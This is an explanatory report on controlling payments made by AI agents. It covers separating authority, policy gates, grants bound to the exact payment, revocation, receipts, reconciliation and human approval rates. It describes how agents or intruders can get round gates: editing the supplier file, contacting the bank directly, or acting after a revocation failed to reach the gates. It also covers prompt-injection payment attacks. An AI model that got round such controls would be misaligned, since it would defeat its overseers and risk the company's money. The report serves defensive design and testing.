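Wu and colleagues apply the test to a transfer by an AI agent in two systems with the same four components: the agent, a policy service, a payment interface and a ledger connection that posts the transfer. In the first system, one party, A, controls all four, as well as the credentials and the power to update and recover them. The required set is {A}, so A can make the transfer alone, even though a diagram would show a separate policy service. In the second system, A still controls the agent's side, but B controls the final check, its rule, its updates and the posting of the transfer. The required set is now {A, B}. A can propose and authorise the transfer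 and assemble the credentials, but cannot move the money unless B's check accepts the transfer.

For the $48,000 payment, the two arrangements might be:

| Power | Shared control | Separated control |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the payment | Software team, through the agent | Software team, through the agent |
| Authorise it or change the rule | Software team | Treasury department |
| Supply or reset the bank credential | Software team | Treasury department |
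| Execute it | Software team, through the gate | Treasury department, through the gate |
| Result of a stolen software-team administrator password | The thief can pay anyone | The thief can only propose payments |

Under shared control, the gate is still worth having because it stops a confused agent. It doesn't stop an intruder who gains the software team's permissions, or an agent that finds an administrator's password on its machine.

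In the separated arrangement, the treasury department holds the credential and can change the rule, so it can pay without any proposal from the agent. Wu and colleagues' second system may have the same weakness. Their result depends on B being unable to post a transfer without A's request, yet B controls the rule that requires the request. Moving power away from the agent's side is an improvement, but preventing any department from paying alone requires a further party, such as a bank that insists on a second release from elsewhere.

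Wu and colleagues test a gate by asking whether the agent's side alone could change the rule, supply everything the rule accepts, switch the gate off or go around it. The second possibility is the easiest to overlook. An agent that can edit the supplier file, like the one in the previous section, can enter a thief's account number, obtain a correctly signed statement that the payee matches the file, and pass the gate. The 90-day condition blocks this only if the agent can't also edit the date of the last change. A secure hardware device that holds the bank key has the same problem if it signs whenever the agent's side sends the right approvals.

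The framework also reveals when human approvers only appear to be independent. If a payment needs two of three approvers but one help desk can reset all three passwords, whoever controls the help desk can supply both approvals.

Wu and colleagues, who work for the Chengdu security company Havenlon, tested a design for the company's own signing device. The design normally requires five domains to produce a signature, including separate controllers for the user's approval and the online service's. But the computer that sends requests to the device can also replace the certificates used to check those approvals. After that, three domains are enough and neither approver is needed. The finding is more believable than those in most company papers because it counts against the employer's own design. It also shows why the list has to include maintenance functions.

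However, the result is only as reliable as the list. One forgotten debugging port or shared administrator can turn {A, B} back into {A}. The paper is not peer-reviewed, its payment cases are constructed models, and it gives no figures for how long the analysis takes. A company can still do the basic version in an afternoon with a table like the one above, if the people who reset the passwords take part.

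### Rules about the request or facts about the world

Attestations take a lot of resources. A parameter rule is a simpler check that looks only at the contents of the tool call, such as the payee, amount and currency. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport. A signed file lists what the agent may do, for example pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a day. Code in the agent's framework pauses each call and compares it with the file. The median decision time was 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements.

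Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, develops the passport and ran the contest behind *APort Vault*. The best-known result in *APort Vault* is that none of 879 attempts at the hardest level extracted a payment. But the policy at that level allowed no payments, so a disconnected payment tool would have produced the same result.

The later replay is more informative because the check had to let some payments through. Under the three policies with limited payees, money went to a barred recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Of the checked runs, 25,370 included a successful payment. Because many runs came from the same contest session, Uchibeke gives a cautious upper bound of 0.38% of sessions for the true failure rate. The bank was simulated. Every input was an attack, so the test can't measure how often the check would refuse an honest customer.

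A parameter rule works well for enforcing a list of allowed payees and an amount limit. It can't detect that the company has already paid invoice 7731, that the supplier was added to a sanctions list this morning, or that the goods never arrived, because none of these facts appears in the call.

Attested facts cover these cases but take more work and time. Someone has to make each source produce signed statements, protect its signing key and keep it running, and every payment has to wait for the slowest source. The test version in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* evaluated its rules in a few millionths of a second, so nearly all the delay comes from fetching the facts.

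The company can do some of this work early. *ZeroGate* (2026) proposes completing policy review and signing once the final action is known, leaving only a short comparison at execution. It warns that a fact held only in a remote system may still need a fresh query, and that preparation is wasted if the action is abandoned. For the supplier payment, the gate could apply the limits and confirm the purchase order the evening before, then retrieve the account details and sanctions status just before paying.

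A sensible order is to apply the parameter rules first, since they are quick and reject the obvious errors, and to collect attestations only for payments that pass.

### In the agent's process, in a proxy or at the bank

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to run a check. The three that matter most for a payment are the agent's own process, a proxy between the agent and the bank, and the bank itself.

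| Place | What the check has to work with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The task, the conversation and the proposed call | A script can contact the bank without passing through it |
| Proxy holding the credential | The exact payment and the attested facts | It lacks the wider task unless the agent passes it on |
| Bank | The instruction and the identity of the credential holder | It usually has no information about the invoice or who asked for the payment |

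A check close to the model generally has more information about the task, but one close to the money is harder to bypass. The easiest place to run a check is inside the agent's process, where Uchibeke's passport runs. Uchibeke states that this design assumes the agent's framework calls the check and has not been compromised. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a research assistant with a small budget, but for a $48,000 payment they rely too heavily on software that reads invoices from strangers.

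A proxy takes more work, because the company has to build it, connect it to the bank and keep it available, but an agent without the credential can't bypass it. A proxy that only inspects traffic while the agent keeps the credential has the same weakness as a check in the agent's process, so a buyer should ask whether a product leaves the credential with the agent.

The bank's check is the hardest to avoid, but the company can't write most of the bank's rules. According to Surapani and colleagues, the large cloud platforms have a related limitation. They can restrict an agent to certain functions, but they pass on the agent's identity without telling the receiving service what the human user authorized the agent to do. A bank in that position can enforce a $50,000 limit and a list of payees, but it can't tell whether the company owes the money.

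Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers, but they found no standard way to deploy them. Each company therefore has to combine the layers itself and test the result, starting by trying to make a payment that bypasses the gate. For the supplier payment, the gate should be a proxy, with the bank's limits as a backup. A check in the agent's process is useful mainly for catching errors early and explaining them to the user.

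### When the check is unavailable

Each source the gate relies on adds a point of failure. If the gate and its three sources each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four are available at once about 99.6% of the time. The company would be unable to make checked payments for nearly three hours a month.

During an outage of the screening service, the gate can either refuse actions (failing closed) or let them through unchecked (failing open). Uchibeke's passport fails closed by default. Operators can switch it to fail open during development or migration, and the log records the change. The setting is worth auditing because a temporary exception is easy to forget. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause an outage, since overloading the screening service would let them bypass its checks.

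Failing closed is clearly right for the supplier payment, because the supplier gets its money a few hours late and the company might owe a small late fee. But a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while the clinic's gate is down may come to harm, so the clinic needs a clinician who can take over the request. A company with urgent payments needs a similar manual route, with its own credential and two-person rule. That route belongs on the list of powers in the authority test because it is designed to allow payments without the gate.

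When the gate refuses a call, it should give the agent the reason. "The account does not match" means the agent should stop, while "the screening service is down" means it should try again later. An agent that can't tell these cases apart may keep trying. At the contest's hardest level, where the agent's instructions told it to call the payment tool, the replay produced 9,385 refused calls in 4,960 runs, almost two per run. Repeated calls do no damage at a gate that always refuses, but they can overload an already overstretched screening service and make a real attack harder to find in the log.

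### Wrong rules, false facts and mistaken requests

Even a gate that works correctly may enforce a wrong rule. The example rule above does not check whether the goods arrived, so it would allow payment for an undelivered order, and the decision would look normal in the log. Running the rule on old payments that turned out badly will reveal some omissions. A purchasing clerk will probably spot others faster than the engineer who wrote the code.

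An attested fact may be false, because a signature proves only which source made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The ledger clerk may have entered the wrong invoice, or the screening service may have failed to recognise a misspelled name. Anyone who steals a source's signing key can also attest anything that source covers. One false fact can also prevent another from being checked. In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, the drug-interaction service also attests whether the drug is a controlled substance, and the rule checks the prescriber's authority for that class of drug only if the attested answer is yes. If the service wrongly attests that the drug isn't controlled, the rule doesn't check the prescriber's authority for it.

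More sources help only if their information comes from different places. If a ledger and a supplier file both copy their data from the same emailed invoice, they will match even if the invoice is forged. A call to the supplier, using a phone number the company already had, is better evidence for a new account number than another database.

The request may also differ from what the person wanted, even when the policy permits it. In the *APort Vault* replay, 79.4% of the runs without a check at one level contained a payment request, nearly always to the approved recipient. Uchibeke counts these requests neither as successful attacks, because the policy allowed such payments, nor as legitimate business, because each followed a message from someone trying to trick the agent. Checking the recipient against an allowed-payee list doesn't establish whether anyone was entitled to request the payment.

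The same can happen without an attacker. Suppose the finance manager has told the agent to pay the supplier's invoices but to hold this one until replacement parts arrive, and the agent overlooks the hold. The invoice is open, the account is right and the screening is clear, so the gate allows the payment. A person who signs off the payment might catch the mistake if the request shows the original instruction. Having the manager record the hold in the purchase ledger would be more reliable, because the ledger would then no longer show the invoice as open for payment.

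## Making sure that what was approved is what was executed

Suppose the gate approves the $48,000 payment at 3 p.m. on Friday. Invoice 7731 is open, the account ending 4417 matches the supplier file, and the sanctions screening is clear. The company sends payments in batches, so the instruction doesn't go to the bank until 9 a.m. on Monday. The approval was correct, but by Monday afternoon the supplier may still have received the wrong amount, the right amount twice, or nothing, because the gate checked the facts as they stood on Friday and the money moves later, in the bank's system.

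### When the facts change after approval

On Saturday the supplier agrees to take back some faulty parts and issues a credit note, so the company owes only $31,000. If the batch still pays $48,000 on Monday, it uses a stale approval. The purchase ledger's attestation was valid for ten minutes, but an expiry time helps only if a program checks it again just before the payment.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance. A claims agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the money goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The first approval was valid, but the new figure needs a senior reviewer's approval, which nobody has given.

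Under the proposed remedy, a controller, which does the job of the gate, stores every input to the decision at the moment of approval, such as the amount, the limit, the approver's authority and the version of the rules. Later changes go into a log whose entries are never altered. When a change affects a stored input, the controller marks the approval as stale and decides again. The program that holds the credentials must also check, immediately before it acts, that the permission is still current, and no new change may enter the log between the check and the action. In the example, the payment stops and the claim goes to a senior reviewer.

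A stale approval remains stale even if the old value returns. If someone changes the supplier's account number on Saturday and restores it on Sunday, a program that compares only Friday's value with Monday's will find no difference, even though two changes in one weekend are a good reason to check again.

A simple check of the amount at payment time would also have caught the $7,200 claim. The problem in Bhadane and colleagues' other example is harder to catch. A senior underwriter reviews a commercial property with three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines and approves the policy. Before the insurer commits to it, an inspector reports a fourth exception. The insured value hasn't changed and a senior approval is on file, so a check of those two facts would pass. The controller needs a record of what the underwriter reviewed to detect the problem.

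To test the design, Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 scripted cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without, and replayed them under two set-ups. One made each decision once and did not recheck it, while the other used the stored inputs and the second check. In 15 of the 42 cases, a later change invalidated an approval. The set-up without a second check acted on all 15, while the other held 14 of the actions before they took effect. In the remaining case, the system sent the action while the approval was still valid, but the facts changed before the action was complete, so the system had to compensate for it afterwards.

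These figures don't show that the design works better than its competitors in practice. The authors deliberately built the comparison system without a second check, so it was bound to miss all 15 changes. They acknowledge that a policy engine could detect many of these changes by re-evaluating each action at execution, but they didn't test one. They also wrote the rules, cases and expected answers themselves, and used no live agent or outside system. Two of the four authors have runctrl.ai email addresses, so they probably have a commercial interest in the approach.

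The replay gives some idea of the extra work and delay. The number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. One of the 15 faultless cases also had to wait because its amount had changed, even though the new amount was within the same approval limit.

The number of needless stops depends on which changes count as relevant. In a separate set of five cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as relevant made 74 new decisions and cancelled five good approvals. A version that looked only at the declared inputs made no new decisions. However, the cases were written for the test, so the relevant inputs were known in advance. A company will pay the $48,000, and log a valid approval, if it forgets to declare credit notes as an input or if the credit note is still in somebody's inbox on Monday morning.

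### When the amount or the payee changes

The instruction can also change after approval while the facts stay the same. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) describes an approved payment of 50.00 that becomes 5,000.00 on its way to the bank, and an approved payment that goes to a different payee. In both cases the login can be valid, the bank message correctly signed and the supplier on the approved list. The signature shows who sent the instruction, but not whether anyone approved this amount for this account. Das submitted the paper as an individual draft to the body that sets internet standards, and the draft has no official standing.

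The remedy is to tie the permission to the exact payment. The gate puts the payment's details into a fixed format and computes a digital fingerprint, which changes if any detail changes. The format has to be exact, because 150, 150.0 and 150.00 would otherwise have three different fingerprints. The choice of details matters even more, because if the gate left out the currency, a payment of 48,000 dollars and one of 48,000 pounds would have the same fingerprint. Das includes the amount, currency, payee, accounts, payment system and purpose.

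EBL-Core, the design in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, published in September 2026, uses such a fingerprint from the decision through to the payment. It has three steps:

1. **Decision.** The gate records its decision together with the payment's fingerprint, the versions of the rules, the evidence, the context and a time limit. This record doesn't yet allow anyone to pay.
2. **Grant.** After a positive decision, the gate can issue a grant for that one payment. The grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". It can never return to "issued".
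3. **Redemption.** To use the grant, the paying program presents it with the actual payment. The gate confirms that the fingerprint matches, that the rules, evidence and context are the same as before, that the time limit hasn't passed and that the grant is unused. If so, the payment takes effect and the grant becomes "consumed" in one indivisible step.

Friday's grant for the $48,000 payment would fail on Monday because it had expired. Even with a longer time limit, it would fail if the gate checked the ledger again, because the ledger now shows a debt of $31,000. The gate would then have to make a new decision.

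This second check is strict. In the paper's example, the context includes the account's balance and a version number for the ledger, so any other payment from the account would invalidate the grant. A company that pays hundreds of suppliers from one account would have to issue each grant just before using it. It could instead include less in the context, but it might then leave out something that matters.

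In the paper's tests on an invented transfer, a small Python version gave the expected answer in all 34 static cases, which included valid, malformed and forbidden requests. It also did so in 15 lifecycle checks with changes such as an expired, revoked or already used grant. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests to redeem the same grant arrived at once; exactly one succeeded, and the test payment took effect once. In another 100 trials, a revocation competed with a redemption, and no payment took effect after a revocation.

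The results show that the rules are precise enough to program, but they are weak evidence of how the rules would work for a real payment. The test kept the grants in one program's memory, where a lock admitted requests one at a time, and the test effect happened under the same lock. A real payment differs because the company making it has no lock that covers the bank's ledger. All four authors work for Havenlon, whose signing device the previous section discussed.

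They are open about the limits. By their own account, EBL-Core does not establish any of the following:

- that the request reflects what the person wanted
- that the evidence is true or the rules are right
- that the signing keys are safe
- that every route to the payment passes through the gate
- that the executing system does as instructed, or that the outcome is correct

### When a retry pays twice

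Suppose instead that there was no credit note, and the bank pays the $48,000 on Monday but its reply gets lost. Resending the instruction would pay the supplier twice, as in the earlier example. But the gate can't distinguish a lost reply from a lost instruction, so if it does nothing after the timeout, the supplier may get no money.

An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a unique reference that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. For this payment it works as follows:

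1. Before the first attempt, the gate creates a key, such as 7731-A9F2, and saves it with the payment, which it marks as pending.
2. It sends the instruction with the key. The bank pays and stores the key with the result.
3. After the timeout, the gate sends the same instruction with the same key.
4. The bank finds the key in its records, makes no second payment and returns the original result.

If the first instruction never arrived, the bank has no record of the key and makes the payment now, so in both cases the bank pays the $48,000 only once.

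The protection fails if the retry has a new key. An agent can easily cause this by responding to an error with a new proposal for the same payment. The gate should therefore derive the key from the approved payment rather than from the attempt. A thief can also invent a new key, or send a used instruction through a second payment provider. To prevent this, Das proposes that the system that posts the payment accept each permission only once, whatever key comes with it. The fingerprint then has to include something like the invoice number, or two separate rent payments for the same amount could look like duplicates.

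A key prevents a duplicate payment only if the bank checks it. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours, it will treat a later retry as a new payment. The company should ask how long the bank keeps keys and whether it refuses a request that reuses a key with a different amount, which is the safe response.

The gate can also crash between paying and marking the grant as consumed. If it paid first, it may pay again when it restarts, and if it marked the grant first, the supplier gets nothing. Das recommends writing "consumed, pending", then paying, then writing "posted". An entry still marked "consumed, pending" after a restart shows that the outcome is uncertain, and the gate can then check with the bank or resend the instruction with the same key.

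Bhadane and colleagues point out that permission to act doesn't guarantee that the action happens exactly once. A receiving system can prevent duplicates by storing the request and its effect in a single transaction. It can also reject writes that rely on an outdated record. If the bank's system does neither and doesn't recognise repeats, the company will find a duplicate payment only when it compares its records with the bank's.

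### When the payment avoids the gate or the bank does something else

A grant protects only payments that can't be made without one, so its protection depends on the custody of the bank credential described earlier. Grants can also help detect payments that bypass the gate. If the gate puts a unique reference on each payment it makes, any payment on the bank statement without a valid reference must have been made another way.

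A correct instruction can also have the wrong effect. Suppose the gate sends the amount in cents, as 4,800,000, and the software that connects it to the bank reads that as dollars. The fingerprint matched when the gate checked it, but the instruction is now for $4.8 million. Or the bank might deduct a $25 fee from the payment, so that the supplier receives $47,975 and still considers the invoice open.

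Das proposes running the check in the component that posts the payment, immediately before posting. That component would compare the live instruction with the grant and refuse the payment if they differed. This would catch the error in cents, but the bank or payment provider has to build it. Das suggests providers could start by accepting the grant and fingerprint as an optional addition to a payment request, so existing customers would not have to change anything. Until its bank offers something similar, a company can check only what it sends and has to find out afterwards what the bank did.

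### When "accepted" is taken for "settled"

A bank's first reply often means only that it has received a properly formed instruction. The bank may still reject the payment for lack of funds or hold it for a fraud check, or the money may come back because the supplier's account has closed. Das warns that settlement is "not a synonym for" a successful reply from the bank's software.

Suppose the agent marks invoice 7731 as paid as soon as the bank accepts the instruction, but the money comes back on Tuesday. The ledger still shows no debt, so when the supplier sends a reminder, the agent checks it and replies that the company has paid. If the company requires a receipt for this payment before paying a second instalment, it may send the second before the first has arrived.

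The log therefore needs separate entries for sent, accepted, settled, rejected and returned. The gate should record a payment as settled only when the bank's record shows that it is final, which happens at different points in different payment systems. If no reply comes, the gate should record the payment's status as unknown, not failed, and ask the bank what happened instead of sending a new payment.

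### When a revocation arrives too late

At 10 a.m. on Monday, the treasury department learns that a fraudster has taken over the supplier's email account and withdraws the agent's permission to pay that supplier. In EBL-Core, revoking a grant and redeeming it both change the same record, so whichever happens first takes effect. If the gate has already redeemed the grant, revoking it has no effect, and the company has to ask the bank to recall the money.

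A company with several gates has a further problem, because the revocation must reach all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, separate six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. Its system queues a message.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. That server stores it.
5. Every gate applies the revocation and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect through any gate during a stated period.

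An administrator's screen could show "revoked" at any of these stages, but only the last two concern what the gates do.

Liu and colleagues built a network of 16 machines, including eight gates. Two servers received revocations, and each passed them on to four gates. When everything worked, the gates refused all 225 test calls that followed a revocation. The team then blocked the link between one server and its gates. The server still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the 225 calls went through, and each changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in another 30 on a second set of machines.

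The experiment shows how many calls can get through while the revocation appears to have arrived. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the team caused the fault and 112 was the number of calls assigned to the four isolated gates.

Another test used a live agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. When the revocation reached the gates, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gates refused them all. When a blocked link kept the revocation from reaching the gates, the agent made 344 more calls over 20 runs. All of them went through, and 145 changes took effect.

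The treasury should therefore treat a revocation as complete only after every gate has confirmed it. Short-lived grants also limit how long a gate that misses a revocation can keep using an old grant. In Das's example, a grant expires after ten seconds. Expiry doesn't help, however, if the same gate can keep issuing new grants.

### Who signs the receipt

How much a receipt for the payment proves depends mainly on who signed it.

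*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a detailed version in which signing happens on the side of the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. The gate signs each decision. A separate recorder signs each event and adds it to a tamper-evident log. A program then checks whether each action with an effect is covered by an approval, whether anything took effect after a refusal, and whether the log is intact. The system issues a certificate only if every check passes. The recorder also keeps replies from outside services, so an auditor can replay the run later even if those services would now return different replies. In a prototype on a single machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task.

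For the $48,000 payment, these records would show which rule the gate applied and the order of events. They would also expose an agent that altered an entry without having the signing keys. But Rhodes and Kang assume that the recorder is honest and that, apart from some small chance of failure, every action enters the record. Their checks can't find a payment that nobody recorded. Rhodes and Kang reduce that risk by giving the credentials only to the component that executes actions. An operator who controls all the signing keys could still write a false history. Rhodes and Kang both work for the company AlphaBitCore.

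*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) has the receiving service sign instead. Under the paper's protocol, called Sello, a bank that received the agent's request would sign a receipt with its own key and encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it. The bank would then publish the receipt in a public log, which independent witnesses also sign. The owner searches the log, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts. Neither the agent nor its operator has the bank's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

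A receipt from the bank would be better evidence of the $48,000 payment than one from the company's own gate, because the bank records the transfer directly and doesn't depend on the agent's account of it. The gate's receipt is still useful for showing why the company approved the payment, which the bank usually doesn't know.

However, Figuera lists several weaknesses. If the agent acts without calling a participating service, there is no receipt. A service can also collude with the operator. The log might return only ten of its twenty receipts, and each of the ten would still pass every check. No service had adopted the protocol when he wrote in May 2026.

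A Sello receipt also has two limitations for payments. It contains only a fingerprint of the request, so the company needs to keep the original instruction to prove the amount. A status of "success" might also mean only that the bank accepted the instruction.

### Comparing the company's log with the bank's ledger

Receipts exist only for recorded actions, and the company may not have every receipt. Reconciliation starts from the bank's list of what left the account, so it can find a payment that is missing from the company's systems.

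Someone who can't make payments through the agent or the gate should get the statement directly from the bank, because the agent could leave something out if it downloaded the statement. The reviewer, or a program, then matches each payment with the gate's log by reference, amount and payee. Comparing only the totals would miss an error such as paying one supplier $48,000 twice and never paying another the $48,000 it was due.

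| Gate's log | Bank's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Two payments | A retry with a new key, or the same instruction sent by two routes |
| No payment | One payment | A manual payment, a forgotten script or a stolen credential |
| One payment, marked as settled | No payment, or a payment and a return | The gate treated "accepted" as "settled" |
| $48,000 to the account ending 4417 | Another amount or account | A fee, a faulty connection or a change after the check |

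The company should reconcile payments often enough that it can still recall a mistaken one, which usually means every day. The reconciliation should also cover every account the agent could reach, including accounts it isn't supposed to use.

The same method works for software. A "deployment succeeded" log entry comes from the program that made the release. To find out what is in use, the company has to check which version each server is running and compare that version's fingerprint with the approved one. A server that was offline during the release may still be running the old code.

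Reconciliation can't stop a payment, and matching records don't show that the company owed the money. If the gate approved a forged invoice and the bank paid it as approved, the two records will still match.

### Tests an assessor can run

An assessor should run these tests on a copy of the gate connected to the bank's test system or, if the bank has none, with tiny payments between the company's own accounts. Each test should start from a payment that succeeds and change one thing, as EBL-Core does. If the assessor changes both the amount and the payee, a refusal doesn't show which change the gate detected.

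The test result has to come from the bank, because a gate could log a refusal after the payment has already gone out. An unaltered payment should also go through before and after each test, because a gate that refuses everything would pass most of the tests.

| Test | What to do | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Altered amount | Get approval for $48, then submit $84 with the same grant. Repeat for the payee, account and currency. | The gate compares each detail tested with the approved payment. It may still miss other details. |
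| Expired approval | Use a grant after its time limit. Separately, cancel the invoice while the grant is still valid. | The gate checks the time and the invoice again before paying. Other facts need their own tests. |
| Reused grant | Pay once, then submit the same grant again. Repeat after restarting the gate. | The gate keeps a lasting record of used grants. This doesn't cover two requests at the same moment. |
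| Simultaneous requests | Send 32 requests with one grant at once. Repeat 100 times with new grants. | The gate allowed only one use per grant under this load. Rare failures remain possible. |
| Late revocation | Revoke the permission, wait until the system reports completion, then try to pay through every gate. Repeat with one gate cut off. | The revocation works at the gates tested, and the system doesn't report completion while one is missing. |
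| Log against ledger | Make a small payment outside the gate without telling the people who reconcile. | They can find an unrecorded payment of this kind on this account. |

If the gate runs on several servers, the simultaneous test requests should go to all of them, since a lock on one server doesn't stop another from using the same grant. Even then, 100 trials without a duplicate payment are reasonable evidence only that duplicates occur in fewer than 3% of such trials.

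The idempotency key also needs its own test, because submitting a used grant doesn't test it. The assessor should block the bank's reply after the bank has paid, then let the gate retry. The bank's record should show only one payment. The assessor should then restart the gate while it is waiting for the reply, because a gate that keeps the key only in memory may lose it.

The revocation test needs to measure how long a revocation takes to reach every gate. If it takes 40 seconds, an agent can go on paying for up to 40 seconds after someone tries to stop it. The company can then decide whether to shorten its grants or pause all payments during that time.

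The comparison with the ledger is the only test in the table that can reveal a route around the gate that the assessor doesn't know about. The test is best repeated without notice and with a different planted error each time, such as a duplicate one month and a payment from a rarely used account the next. A year of reconciliation reports with no differences could mean every payment was correct or nobody is making the comparison. If staff find the planted payment while the company could still recall a real one, the comparison happens soon enough to be useful.

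## When approval by a person adds control

A person approving the $48,000 payment may catch a mistake that the gate's rules miss, such as the overlooked instruction to hold the invoice. But approval adds control only under certain conditions, which many approval screens don't meet.

### What an approver needs

The approver has to see the exact action in readable form, such as "Pay $48,000 to the supplier's account ending 4417 for invoice 7731", and when the bank can no longer recall the payment. Coding agents often show a raw command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make such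 decisions, recommends that prompts make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer. The details on the screen should also be the ones in the grant's fingerprint. Otherwise the approver may release a different payment from the one shown.

The approver needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent wrote the line "invoice matched, account verified" on the approval screen, the approver is only reading the agent's assessment of its own work. People tend to accept a computer's output without looking for other information, which psychologists call automation bias. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this bias with harmless-looking summaries. The approval screen should therefore take the invoice and the account number directly from the ledger and the supplier file.

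The approver needs time to examine that evidence and the authority to refuse. A clerk who has to justify every refusal to an impatient manager will soon stop refusing. The approver should be able to refuse on suspicion alone, and the gate should block the action if the approver doesn't respond.

Finally, the approver should not have helped prepare the request. Someone who wrote the agent's instructions or corrected its draft tends to see what they meant to write. Banks apply the same idea through dual control, often with a phone call to the payee.

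### How three people approved Citibank's $894 million mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank paid $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and mistakenly sent them another $894 million of its own money. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), an opinion by the Second Circuit appeals court in the lawsuit that followed, describes how this happened.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon took out in 2016. Some lenders were exchanging their shares for a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest accrued so far. In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the whole loan as repaid, send out the interest and direct the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank.

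Flexcube sent payments out by wire unless an employee overrode the default. To keep the principal in the bank, the employee had to enter the wash account in three fields, called FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The employee who set up the transaction filled in only PRINCIPAL. Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required a second employee to check the entry and a senior manager to approve it, but all three believed that one field was enough. The checker wrote to the manager that the principal was going to the wash account, and the manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

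When the checker went to release the payment, a warning appeared: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." It didn't show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. He wanted the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES" to continue. A correct payment would presumably have produced the same warning, so he couldn't use it to detect the error. Screenshots taken afterwards showed $894 million under "Amount Paid", but the first employee assumed that this money had gone to the wash account.

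The three approvals added little control because all three people misunderstood the software in the same way. A fourth colleague with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. The checker had also told the first employee to start the transaction, so he had some part in preparing it. A line reading "Total leaving the bank: $902 million" might have alerted any of them. Code could have caught the error more reliably. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so a rule blocking any payment larger than the amount received for it would have stopped the transfer.

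The checker found the error at about nine the next morning during routine reconciliation, and Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten others, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so these lenders had received far more than they could have got by selling.

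The trial court ruled in February 2021 that the lenders could keep the money. It relied on "discharge for value", a New York rule that can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. In September 2022 the appeal court vacated that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the loan wasn't due for another three years and that the circumstances had given the lenders notice that something was wrong. *2nd circ gives citi win in 500m revlon wire transfer fight* (2022) reports that the judges called the earlier result a "huge windfall". Citibank had tried to recall the money within a day, but winning the appeal took two years of litigation.

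### Approval rates and what people miss

The Citibank employees were dealing with one unusual transaction. People who supervise AI agents may get dozens of requests a day, and most of them are harmless.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% and argues that the human check isn't working as designed. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests.

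A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that classifies each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

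The testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline may reflect approval fatigue, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start, so fewer prompts alone would probably not have made them good reviewers.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the study to justify making its automated reviewer the default. The testers were also working on someone else's project with nothing of their own to lose, and a treasurer releasing the company's money may well take more care. But these limitations probably don't fully explain such a large gap.

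Results are better, though hardly good, when supervision is a person's only task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. The figure falls to 32% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. These 34 participants spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

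All of them saw a plain description of each action, including the amount or recipient, so readable prompts are not enough. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions referred to them. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control. The study is a single-author preprint and used no real accounts or money.

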